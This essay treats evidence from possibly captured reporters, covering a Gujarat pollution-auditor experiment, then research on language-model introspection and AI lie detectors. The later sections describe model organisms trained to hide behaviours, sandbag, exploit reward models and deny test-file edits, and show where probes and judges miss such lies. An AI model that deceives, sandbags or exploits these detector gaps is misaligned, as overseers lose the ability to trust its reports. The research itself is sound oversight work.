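| 50% | 2 | 1.9 | 67% |
| 20% | 5 | 4.2 | 83% |
| 10% | 10 | 6.9 | 91% |
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 17 | 99% |

If a buyer starts with even odds and wants to be 95% sure, the chance of capture can be at most 5.3%. The same limit applies to the share of lies that a detector with no false alarms can miss.

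Past a certain point, the buyer should spend money on a more independent inspector instead of a better test. If the inspector has a 10% chance of being captured and the test misses 5% of crashed cars, a car that passes is 87% likely to be sound. A perfect test would raise this to 91%, while keeping the old test and reducing the chance of capture to 1% would raise it to 94%.

A "fail" is as convincing as one from an inspector nobody could capture. Captured inspectors never fail a car, so every "fail" comes from an honest inspector, and its likelihood ratio depends only on the test's accuracy.

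These calculations assume that capture is equally likely whatever the state of the car, but the owner of a crashed car has more reason to bribe an inspector or look for a lenient one. The limit then depends on the chance of capture among crashed cars, which may be much higher than the average. An inspector who is honest with 95% of all sellers could still be useless to the buyer if the other 5% are the ones selling crashed cars.

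A second inspector can help a great deal if her capture is independent of the first one's. If each has a 10% chance of being captured and both tests are perfect, a crashed car passes twice only when both inspectors are captured. If the captures are independent, this happens 1% of the time, so two passes can have a likelihood ratio of 100. If the same company owns both inspectors and captures them together, the ratio stays at 10. If the second inspector is captured in half the cases where the first one is, the ratio is 20.

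Adding more inspectors strengthens the evidence only up to a limit, as did collecting more signs of nervousness. If there is a 2% chance that the whole trade is under pressure to pass every car, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 50, even if a hundred inspectors agree.

Inspectors who start out independent may not stay independent. In a working paper, Bull and Watson (2000) describe three people who know whether an event happened. Under their contract, if at least two of them tell the court that it did, the third must pay $1 to each of the others. If the event happened, nobody gains by being the only one to keep quiet, so the contract seems to bring out the truth. But the person who owes the money can offer one of the others $1.50 to keep quiet with him. He saves 50 cents, the person he bribes gains 50 cents, and the court hears from only one witness. A listener who relies on agreement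 among checkers therefore needs some reason to think they can't make such deals.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested what happens when the plant does neither.

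Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the existing rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Most of the plants made textiles, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

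The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

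Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The auditors didn't know this might happen, and the results had no effect on their pay. The clearest discrepancy was in particles from boiler chimneys. The auditors reported 93% of these readings as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. A reading just under the limit shows compliance without looking suspiciously good, and 73% of the auditors' readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

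The next table covers all the pollutants. Its last two rows follow from the first two, if the repeat readings are correct and auditors passed every reading that was really within the limit. If auditors failed any of those readings, they must have passed more that were over the limit, and a "pass" is even weaker evidence that a reading was within it.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
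|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, repeat reading | 56% | 62% |
| Within the limit, auditor's reading | 85% | 67% |
| Highest possible likelihood ratio of a "pass" | 1.5 | 7 |
| Highest possible chance that a "pass" is correct | 66% | 92% |

At plants that hired their own auditor, the auditors passed at least 65% of the readings that were above the limit. A regulator who knew that 56% of all readings were within the limit could therefore be at most 66% confident that a reading marked "pass" was within it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

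Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the other plants they audited. Differences between auditors therefore cannot explain the improvement. Whether an auditor was captured depended on the arrangement she worked under as well as on her character.

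The experiment does not show which part of the new system mattered most, since the researchers introduced it as a package. Assigned auditors reported sharply higher pollution when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the pay change had an effect of its own. But it came at the same time for all of them, so other causes are possible. Some false reporting also continued. Of the assigned auditors' particle readings, 39% were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

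The reform also left audits scheduled in advance. Managers who know when the auditor is coming can run the plant's filters that day and switch them off afterwards. Even an honest and competent auditor would then report that a dirty plant was clean, because she measured it while the filters were running.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants that had been under the new system. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 when the influence of the top 1% of readings is limited. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest audit because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

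## Whether AI systems can report accurately on themselves

An auditor can check a factory manager's report on emissions by putting an instrument in the chimney. A programmer who wants to know why an AI system wrote a certain line of code, or whether it has a goal it hasn't mentioned, will usually just ask it. Even an honest answer may be wrong, because the system may have little information about its own workings.

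The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour without realising it. A language model can also give a plausible account of itself without any access to the state it describes, because it has learned from text in which people describe their thoughts and other writers describe what AI systems are like. Such an account may still be true. For example, a model that says it is a language model is right, but perhaps only because it was trained to say so.

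*Introspection* means reporting an internal state because of that state, rather than inferring it from outside information. An accurate report isn't enough to establish introspection. A fuel gauge stuck at the halfway mark is correct whenever the tank is half full, so a mechanic tests it by draining some petrol and watching the needle. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way, by changing its activations and seeing whether its self-report changes.

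### Injecting a thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes the best-known experiments of this kind, which were done at Anthropic on nine Claude models. Lindsey set four requirements for introspection. The report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes. The model must not infer the state from its own earlier output, and it must recognise the state before putting it into words. The last requirement excludes a model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" only because someone has pushed its activations towards that word. Lindsey had only indirect evidence that the models met this last requirement.

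For the concept of bread, for example, Lindsey asked the model to tell him about bread and recorded its activations just before it answered. He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a vector (a list of numbers) that represents bread. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model read the question and answered, he added the bread vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to its activations at one *layer*, one of the successive stages in which a model processes text.

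Another model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it reported detecting an injected thought before mentioning bread, and then named bread as the thought. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, Anthropic's public models claimed to detect a thought in none of 100 trials, though their actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some unreleased versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, raised false alarms much more often.

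Lindsey tested whether injection simply makes a model more inclined to say "yes" by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no". He found no increase in "yes" answers. The wording of the main question mattered a great deal. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested introspection. The models did much better when he told them what to look for. All the tests predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not hold for later models.

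Lindsey also found a way to mislead a model about its own intentions. He showed it a sentence, forced it to respond with the unrelated word "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When he added a vector representing "bread" to the activations from before the response, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. This answer depended on its earlier activations, as introspection requires, but was false. Someone who can alter a model's internal states can therefore cause it to make an honest error about itself.

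### Noticing a change without identifying it

A listener usually wants to know what a model's goal or reason is, not just that something inside it is odd. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with public weights. The rates in this table exclude incoherent answers and come from whichever layer gave the highest figure.

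| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Says it detects an injected thought | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Names the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Says it detects a thought when there is none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Both models detected that a concept had been injected far more often than they could identify it. "Apple" was the most common wrong answer for both, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21.3% of Llama's. The wrong answers were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models could partly recognize the injected concept, their wrong answers should have been related to it instead.

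Lederman and Mahowald then made the model say the injected word before the question, for example "Bread" in place of "Ok". At one layer, this raised how often Qwen correctly identified the word from 6.1% to 23.8%. It raised detection by at most 11.4 percentage points. Identification also fell sharply when they stopped the injection before the model began answering.

They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Injecting the concept "bread" makes a model more likely to output the word "bread", so the guess is sometimes right even though the model hasn't recognised the concept. If so, the model's report can indicate that something is unusual, but it can't reliably identify what.

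A negative answer is weak evidence that there was no injection. Qwen failed to report 46% of injections at the layer where it detected them best. If half of all trials include an injection, a trial still has about a 32% chance of including one when the model answers anything other than "yes".

The positive answers are also open to doubt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say "yes" when the researchers asked whether *another* model had an injected thought, which it had no way of knowing, as when they asked about itself. Even at a layer and strength where this bias was small, Qwen under injection said in 29% of its coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often there to the question about its own injected thoughts, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence of introspection.

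In small models, injecting a thought may push the model towards answering "yes" to unrelated questions about as much as to a question about injected thoughts. Hahami, Sinha and Jain, in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), compared the question about injected thoughts with questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, an injection pushed the model towards "yes" almost equally for both. They note that much larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may not share this problem.

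### Do these tests require introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models could pass two leading types of introspection test without introspecting. One is injection. In the other, which Li Ji-An and colleagues published in 2025, researchers compute a score from a model's activations as it processes each of a set of sentences, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and label each sentence by whether its score is high or low. They then show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Because the labels come from the model's own activations, a model that predicts them seems to be introspecting.

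But the activations depend on the sentence, so the model may be able to predict the labels from the words alone. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the numbers that represent each word before the model processes the sentence. It predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. When they used labels that still came from the model's activations but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always giving the more common label.

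In a related test, a model's instructions contain a false statement that conflicts with what it has learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. The model's activations are sorted into three groups by how strongly they favour the learned fact, and the model has to predict which group they fall into. In earlier work, a Llama model was right 46% of the time and a Gemma model 48%. Classifiers that saw only the two names, "Paris" and "Rome", were right 49% and 55% of the time.

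The text alone can't explain a model's success in Lindsey's injection test, because it is the same whether or not someone has altered the model's activations. Singh and colleagues suggest that models react to anything unusual, whatever caused it. In Lindsey's experiment, a model's state was unusual exactly when someone had altered its activations, so his results can't distinguish detecting the alteration from reacting to an unusual state.

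Singh and colleagues tested whether models could tell a concept injected into their activations from one suggested by the prompt. In some trials, they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. A Llama and a Qwen model, which had both detected real injections with few false alarms, often called these trials injections too. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. The polygraph has a similar weakness, since it responds to fear as well as to lying. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models because their activations are not accessible outside Anthropic.

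Singh and colleagues also think that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its own states as states. A short program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold might detect injections very reliably, but it would not be monitoring itself in that sense. They conclude only that these tests don't show that models can introspect, not that models can't.

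Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reject the contrast between introspection and detecting anomalies. They follow Lindsey, who counts noticing an internal change as introspection if the report depends on the change, doesn't come from reading the model's own output, and isn't just the change put directly into words. They gave models a list of ten words, injected a concept at one of them or none, and asked which one it was. Three models chose the right word in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten. The researchers had selected these concepts because the models located them well.

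Zou and colleagues also traced how the models produce this answer. A model contains many *attention heads*, which carry information from one place in the text to another. In each model, a group of 32 heads affected whether it reported a change, and one or two later heads affected which word it named. The researchers copied the outputs of the 32 heads from a trial with an injection at one word, and the outputs of the later heads from a trial with an injection at a different word. The model then named the word from the later heads' trial about 38% to 40% of the time, and the word from the 32 heads' trial 3% to 5% of the time.

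This is good evidence that the reports depend on internal changes, but it only partly answers the objection that a model may confuse an injection with a strange prompt. In one control, the researchers put the word for the concept into the list without an injection. The models were poor at picking it out, so the word alone doesn't explain their success. But the models could answer only with one of the ten positions or "none", so they couldn't indicate that a change came from the text rather than an injection. False alarms were also more common than in Lindsey's test. Llama reported a change in 37% of the trials without one, and in 87% of such trials when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

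Finding the altered text may also be too easy a task to reveal much about introspection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked the model OLMo 3 32B which one. They compared its answers with those of an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end of the main training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even when the model was untrained and its weights were random, the probe scored 37.2%, far above the 11% expected by chance.

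The injection therefore leaves an obvious trace, and a model can learn to report it without being able to examine the rest of its computation. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on where the researchers injected the vector, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when they injected it six layers later.

These results give a listener little reason to trust a model's account of its goals or reasoning merely because the model can detect an injection. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have access to their own states that an outsider lacks, but only for certain tasks and in favourable conditions.

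### Training models to describe themselves

If models are poor at describing themselves, developers could try to train them to do it better. To do this, they need models they already know the truth about. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and fine-tuned each one to behave in a particular way. One copy might play a dishonest car mechanic who understates safety problems, and another might add new errors when asked to fix spelling.

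They then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they could add to any copy. They asked each copy, with the adapter attached, whether it had any unusual characteristics, and adjusted only the adapter until the copies described their own behaviour correctly. In a further round of training, they rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. An auditor can attach the finished adapter to a new copy with unknown behaviour and ask it the same question.

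Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as secretly promoting a country's interests, and were trained not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads activations or other internal data. Up to nine of the ten guesses can be wrong in a successful investigation, so an auditor would still have to test each one.

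The adapter did less well with a model that had been through more elaborate training. Researchers had trained this model to exploit 52 known biases in a *reward model*, a program that scores answers during training, and to hide this. When Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions, it reported 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a behaviour that nobody had directly trained it to show. But it never mentioned the goal that explained all these behaviours, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

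The adapter was also tested on two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on tests. Ten other detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably. With a version of the adapter whose training included examples of sandbagging, the two models claimed to sandbag in some way in 33.0% of answers. Models with other hidden behaviours falsely claimed this in 15.8%. One such claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which raises a 10% chance of sandbagging to 19% and a 50% chance to 68%.

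An auditor can ask the same model hundreds of questions, but the answers are not independent, so he can't multiply by 2.1 for each one. They show him how often this model claims to sandbag, and he needs to know how much that rate varies among models that don't sandbag. In this experiment, both sandbaggers made the claim more often than any of the other models. Two sandbaggers are too few to set the threshold, and the adapter didn't correctly describe what either of them was doing.

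Self-report fine-tuning, which researchers proposed in November 2025, trains a model to admit factual mistakes in the hope that it will also admit to hidden objectives. In the main tests, the researchers wrote the hidden objective into the model's instructions, where the model could read it, so the training mainly had to make the model willing to tell the truth. The introspection adapter's task is harder because the model has to describe behaviour that training has encoded in its weights.

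Split personality training, from February 2026, uses an adapter that stays off while the model works. The auditor then turns it on, and a second "honest" personality reviews the answer using activations left over from the work. This review covers one particular answer, while an introspection adapter describes general habits. In July 2026, Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained small models on the narrower task of reporting injections, which made the models better at finding which sentence an injection had altered.

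Training can also produce accurate reports that don't depend on the state they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report the strength of a single internal signal. The reports closely matched the true values on new text. But when the researchers replaced the signal's value while the model was running, the reports for many signals, especially those in later layers, bore no relation to the new value. The models had learned to predict the signal from other things that usually occur with it.

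A fuel gauge that ran off the odometer would have the same fault. It would seem accurate as long as the driver filled the tank at regular intervals, but it would not show the loss if a thief siphoned off petrol. Tang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by also training the models on values that they had replaced. These models also reported more accurately on unfamiliar kinds of text. However, a model trained this way to report some signals could not report others it hadn't been trained on.

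Introspection adapters pass part of this test. Every copy of the model gets the same adapter, so if two copies describe themselves differently, the cause must be something that fine-tuning changed in them. That could be the behaviour itself or a by-product of the training. Shenoy and colleagues tried to remove obvious by-products, for example by deleting explicit mentions of a rule from the examples that taught it. A stricter test would change the behaviour but keep every other effect of the training, which is much harder than changing a single number.

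### Testimony or measurement

When a seller says his car has never crashed, a buyer wants to know whether the seller is sincere and whether he knows the car's history. A driver doesn't ask whether a fuel gauge is sincere. He trusts it because it has been accurate in the past and he has some idea of how it works.

With an adapter attached, a model might output "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". It makes more sense to treat this sentence as a measurement expressed in words than as a confession, because the same model's output may deny the behaviour when the adapter is off, and Shenoy and colleagues chose the first-person wording when they wrote the training examples. An auditor should therefore ask for the adapter's hit rate and false-alarm rate rather than judge whether the model seems honest.

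This helps the auditor, because a speaker's incentives can make testimony worthless. The adapter got true descriptions at least some of the time from 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, although all of them had been trained not to confess. But its accuracy depends on its calibration. Shenoy and colleagues calibrated it on behaviours they had planted in copies of one model, and an undesirable habit that arises by accident may leave a different trace.

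A developer may worry about a behaviour that was already in the original model before anyone made the copies or trained the adapter, and the researchers did test this case. For two such behaviours, the adapter produced a correct description in 8% and 10% of answers. When the researchers added the same behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. Without an adapter, none of the models' answers acknowledged either behaviour.

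An ordinary answer from a model with no adapter is closer to testimony, since a listener has to consider whether the model has reasons to mislead. Lie detectors are meant to detect whether the model is lying in such an answer, but finding no lie would not show that the model had access to the state it described.

### Reports of conscious experience

Some of the models in Lindsey's experiment claimed to have emotional reactions to an injected thought. He points out that his method could confirm only that the model had noticed an injection and named the right concept, so the rest of the answer might have been invented. Qwen's claims to feel as though it had hands are a reason for caution, since researchers made those claims common simply by altering its activations.

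Researchers can check an AI system's report of a behaviour they planted in it, but they have no comparable way to check a report of conscious experience, meaning that there is something it feels like to be the system. Nobody knows how to put an experience into a model and confirm by other means that it is there, and people who study consciousness disagree about what would count as evidence. Without known cases to check reports against, an auditor can't calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

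A model's statement that it has a feeling is poor evidence that it does. Human writing is full of descriptions of feelings, and a model that has learned to imitate that writing can describe feelings whether or not it has them. If a model would say "I feel sad" equally often in both cases, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives a listener no evidence either way.

One proposal is to judge an AI system's self-reports by what caused them. Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. On this view, a model's claim to be sad deserves more weight if it comes from an internal state that works in some ways like sadness than if the model is repeating a phrase from its training. To tell which, researchers could search the training data for the phrase, or alter the suspected state and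 see whether the report changes.

Siyuan Song and colleagues object that this definition is too easy to satisfy, because a model might infer its state by reading its own output, as an outsider could. They studied *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, and found that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

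Tracing the cause of a report can give a listener reason to dismiss it. If a model keeps saying it is sad after researchers remove the state that supposedly makes it sad, the report is not evidence about that state. If the report changes, that shows it depends on the state, but not that the state feels like anything. Robert Long has proposed training models to introspect. A developer could do this using questions with known answers before asking about experience. Lederman and Mahowald's results are reason for caution even then, because their models missed many changes in themselves and usually couldn't identify the ones they detected.

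A developer can train a model to deny having feelings as easily as to claim them. If the model's answer comes only from this training, a denial is no better evidence than a claim.

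## How well lie detectors work on AI systems

A model that could report its own states perfectly could still lie about them. If a coding agent denies altering the tests, the programmer can look for signs of lying, but not the sweating or looking away that a car buyer might notice in a seller. The agent often writes out its reasoning, and researchers with access to the model can also record its activations and question it thousands of times.

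The simplest detector is a *judge*, a second language model that reads the first model's chain of thought and answer and rates how likely the answer is to be a lie. This is easy when the reasoning contains a sentence such as "I changed the test file, but I should deny it", but the judge has little evidence when the model writes no reasoning or leaves out the part that would reveal the lie.

An activation probe is meant to detect lies from a model's activations, so it doesn't depend on written reasoning. Researchers record the activations while the model lies and while it tells the truth, then fit a formula that gives the lies higher scores. In the common linear probe, the formula multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

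Other detectors use the model's answers to follow-up questions. The questions may be about the suspected lie, such as "Did you lie?", or unrelated to it. A lying model and an honest one may both answer "no", but with different probabilities or different activations. A classifier can learn to detect lying from these differences.

### Early results

In 2023, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector based on follow-up questions. After a suspected lie, they asked the model a series of unrelated yes/no questions and trained a classifier on the probabilities of its answers. Cooney and colleagues report that the detector had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies that served a goal, which means it scored the lie higher than an honest answer in about three out of four pairs.

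In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes and reported that the probes caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) and flags a response as a lie if its average score exceeds a threshold. The threshold should have been the average that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed, but the code used the score that only 1% of individual tokens exceed. With the correct threshold, the share of lies caught on a role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

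The correction matters most to a listener who wants to rely on an unflagged report. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1% and half of all reports are lies. If a detector catches 96% of lies, an unflagged report has a 4% chance of being a lie. If it catches 73.2%, the chance is 21%.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared four detectors in June 2026: a judge, a linear probe of Goldowsky-Dill's type, Pacchiardi's method with 50 unrelated questions, and a new "Did-You-Lie" probe. To train the new probe, they told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie, and asked them which country a city is in. They then asked each model whether it had lied, and trained the probe on the model's activations at the "yes" or "no".

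The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, rated each answer from 0 to 10 without seeing any instructions to lie. A rating of 8 or more counted as a flag. The researchers set the other detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

The researchers first tested lies that models told on instruction or under pressure. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again with a prompt that encouraged either honesty or lying. Half of the prompts for lying also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. They used 31 models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights).

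All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and a detector's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. But the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B and only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the comparison. The judge scored above 0.9 on most models but 0.53, close to guessing, on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. So some of the judge's improvement probably comes from newer models writing out more reasoning.

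An auditor worries more about lies that nobody asked for, such as a model denying a goal it picked up in training. Researchers know of few examples, so they make *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Cooney and colleagues made 13, covering seven behaviours, from two closely related Qwen models. One organism assumed that every user was a woman. It chose feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denied having any idea of the user's gender when asked directly. Another deliberately made mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages.

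To make each organism, the researchers described the hidden behaviour in a prompt, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, and had another model tidy them. They then fine-tuned the original model on the tidied responses, without the prompt. The resulting organism reasoned openly about the hidden behaviour in its chain of thought but denied it in its answers.

The detectors that didn't read the chain of thought did much worse on these organisms. The figures are medians:

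| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The linear probe's AUROC was 0.75, so its scores contained some information about lying, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance because the threshold set on ordinary answers was in the wrong place. A better threshold could raise balanced accuracy to at most 0.68 if the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width. An auditor would need known lies from the same model to find the best threshold.

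To test whether training caused the drop, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a prompt. The linear probe and the unrelated questions still scored near chance, so they seem unable to detect this sort of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its poor result on the trained versions.

The judge scored 0.82 on the organisms, but the choice of test cases helped it. To be sure an organism was lying, the researchers kept only responses whose chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief, and the judge read that same chain of thought. The test therefore excluded lies that left no trace there, so the result doesn't show how often a judge would miss such lies.

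### What a probe may be detecting

A probe trained to detect lies may instead learn to detect some other property that the lies in its training examples share, such as following an instruction to deceive. It may then fail on new lies that lack that property.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. For example, they told a model that it was a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer and asked whether the Earth travels around the Sun. They compared its false answers with the true ones it gave as a helpful assistant. Most probes seemed to do well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

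But in that test, a probe could do well just by detecting the instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same character instruction. The AUROC of the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it usually gave the true answer the higher score for lying. The AUROCs of two other probes hardly changed.

Von Klinski and colleagues also tested whether probes flag disobedience as lying. They asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes tended to flag the correct answer as the lie.

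They then trained a new probe partly on examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, so only the true answer disobeyed. Its AUROC was at least 0.90 on the character tests for all three models they studied, and perfect on the brackets test for Llama. But they had designed its training to remove exactly that confusion, and there may well be others. On the newer model Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe did almost perfectly on the brackets test but scored only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character instruction.

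An average over different kinds of lies can hide such failures. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a detector on two Llama models, using a test that mixed lies the models were instructed to tell with lies they told without instruction. The detector identified the instructed lies almost perfectly but could barely distinguish the uninstructed ones from honest answers.

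### Was the model lying?

A lie detector may also score low because the test labels some honest statements as lies. Suppose the model believes a fifth of the "lies" in a test. A perfect detector would not flag those statements, so its measured hit rate would be only 80%.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this problem is the main obstacle to progress. They are mostly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector for that, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues think researchers don't yet have enough.

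One difficulty is that a model may give false answers by reflex. If researchers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, it may learn only which words to produce when it sees the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Similarly, an opossum that plays dead fools a predator without any idea of what the predator will think.

Role-play is another difficulty, since an actor who says false things on stage isn't lying to the audience. In one test meant to measure honesty, a model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would likely write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

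A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had trouble getting Gemini to say otherwise. They take this as evidence that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If they are right, a researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini normally gives its real name would be labelling an honest error. By contrast, models playing more far-fetched characters usually went back to their own identity when told to stop role-playing.

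The answer key used to label a response as a lie can also be wrong. Some of the "lies" in Liars' Bench, a published set of tests, are answers marked wrong that models gave to questions about dangerous science after researchers had made the correct answer seem harmful. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of these supposed lies. The checking model may have been wrong in some cases, but in others the supposed liar may have given the right answer.

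A researcher can be certain that a model lied only by showing that it believed the opposite of what it said, which is itself a form of lie detection. A test of a lie detector can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose, and these may be easier to detect than the lies an auditor most needs to find.

### Attempts to get around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider several ways to obtain better examples. One is to look for statements that the model knows are false, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone. Cooney and colleagues took this easier approach, but it still requires knowing what the model believes and deciding whether a line spoken by a character counts as false.

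A chain of thought that contains a plan to deceive is good evidence of a lie. Smith and colleagues consider such reasoning a sound basis for labeling lies by current models. But any lie that the model doesn't plan in writing would be labeled honest. Researchers might then build a detector that works only on lies with a written plan and have no way to notice. More capable models may be able to deceive without writing down a plan.

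Researchers can also train a belief into a model and then train the model to deny it. They still have to check that the model acquired the belief, which is harder the better the model hides it. One solution is to use beliefs that affect other behaviour. Cooney and colleagues gave their gender organisms new tasks where the user's gender mattered but the question didn't mention it. Organisms built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. On 94% of new maths questions, their maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

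An AI agent's actions can give similar evidence. If it edits a test file and then says it left the file alone, its actions contradict its report. But real incidents have many possible explanations, including an honest mistake or a habit that training happened to reward.

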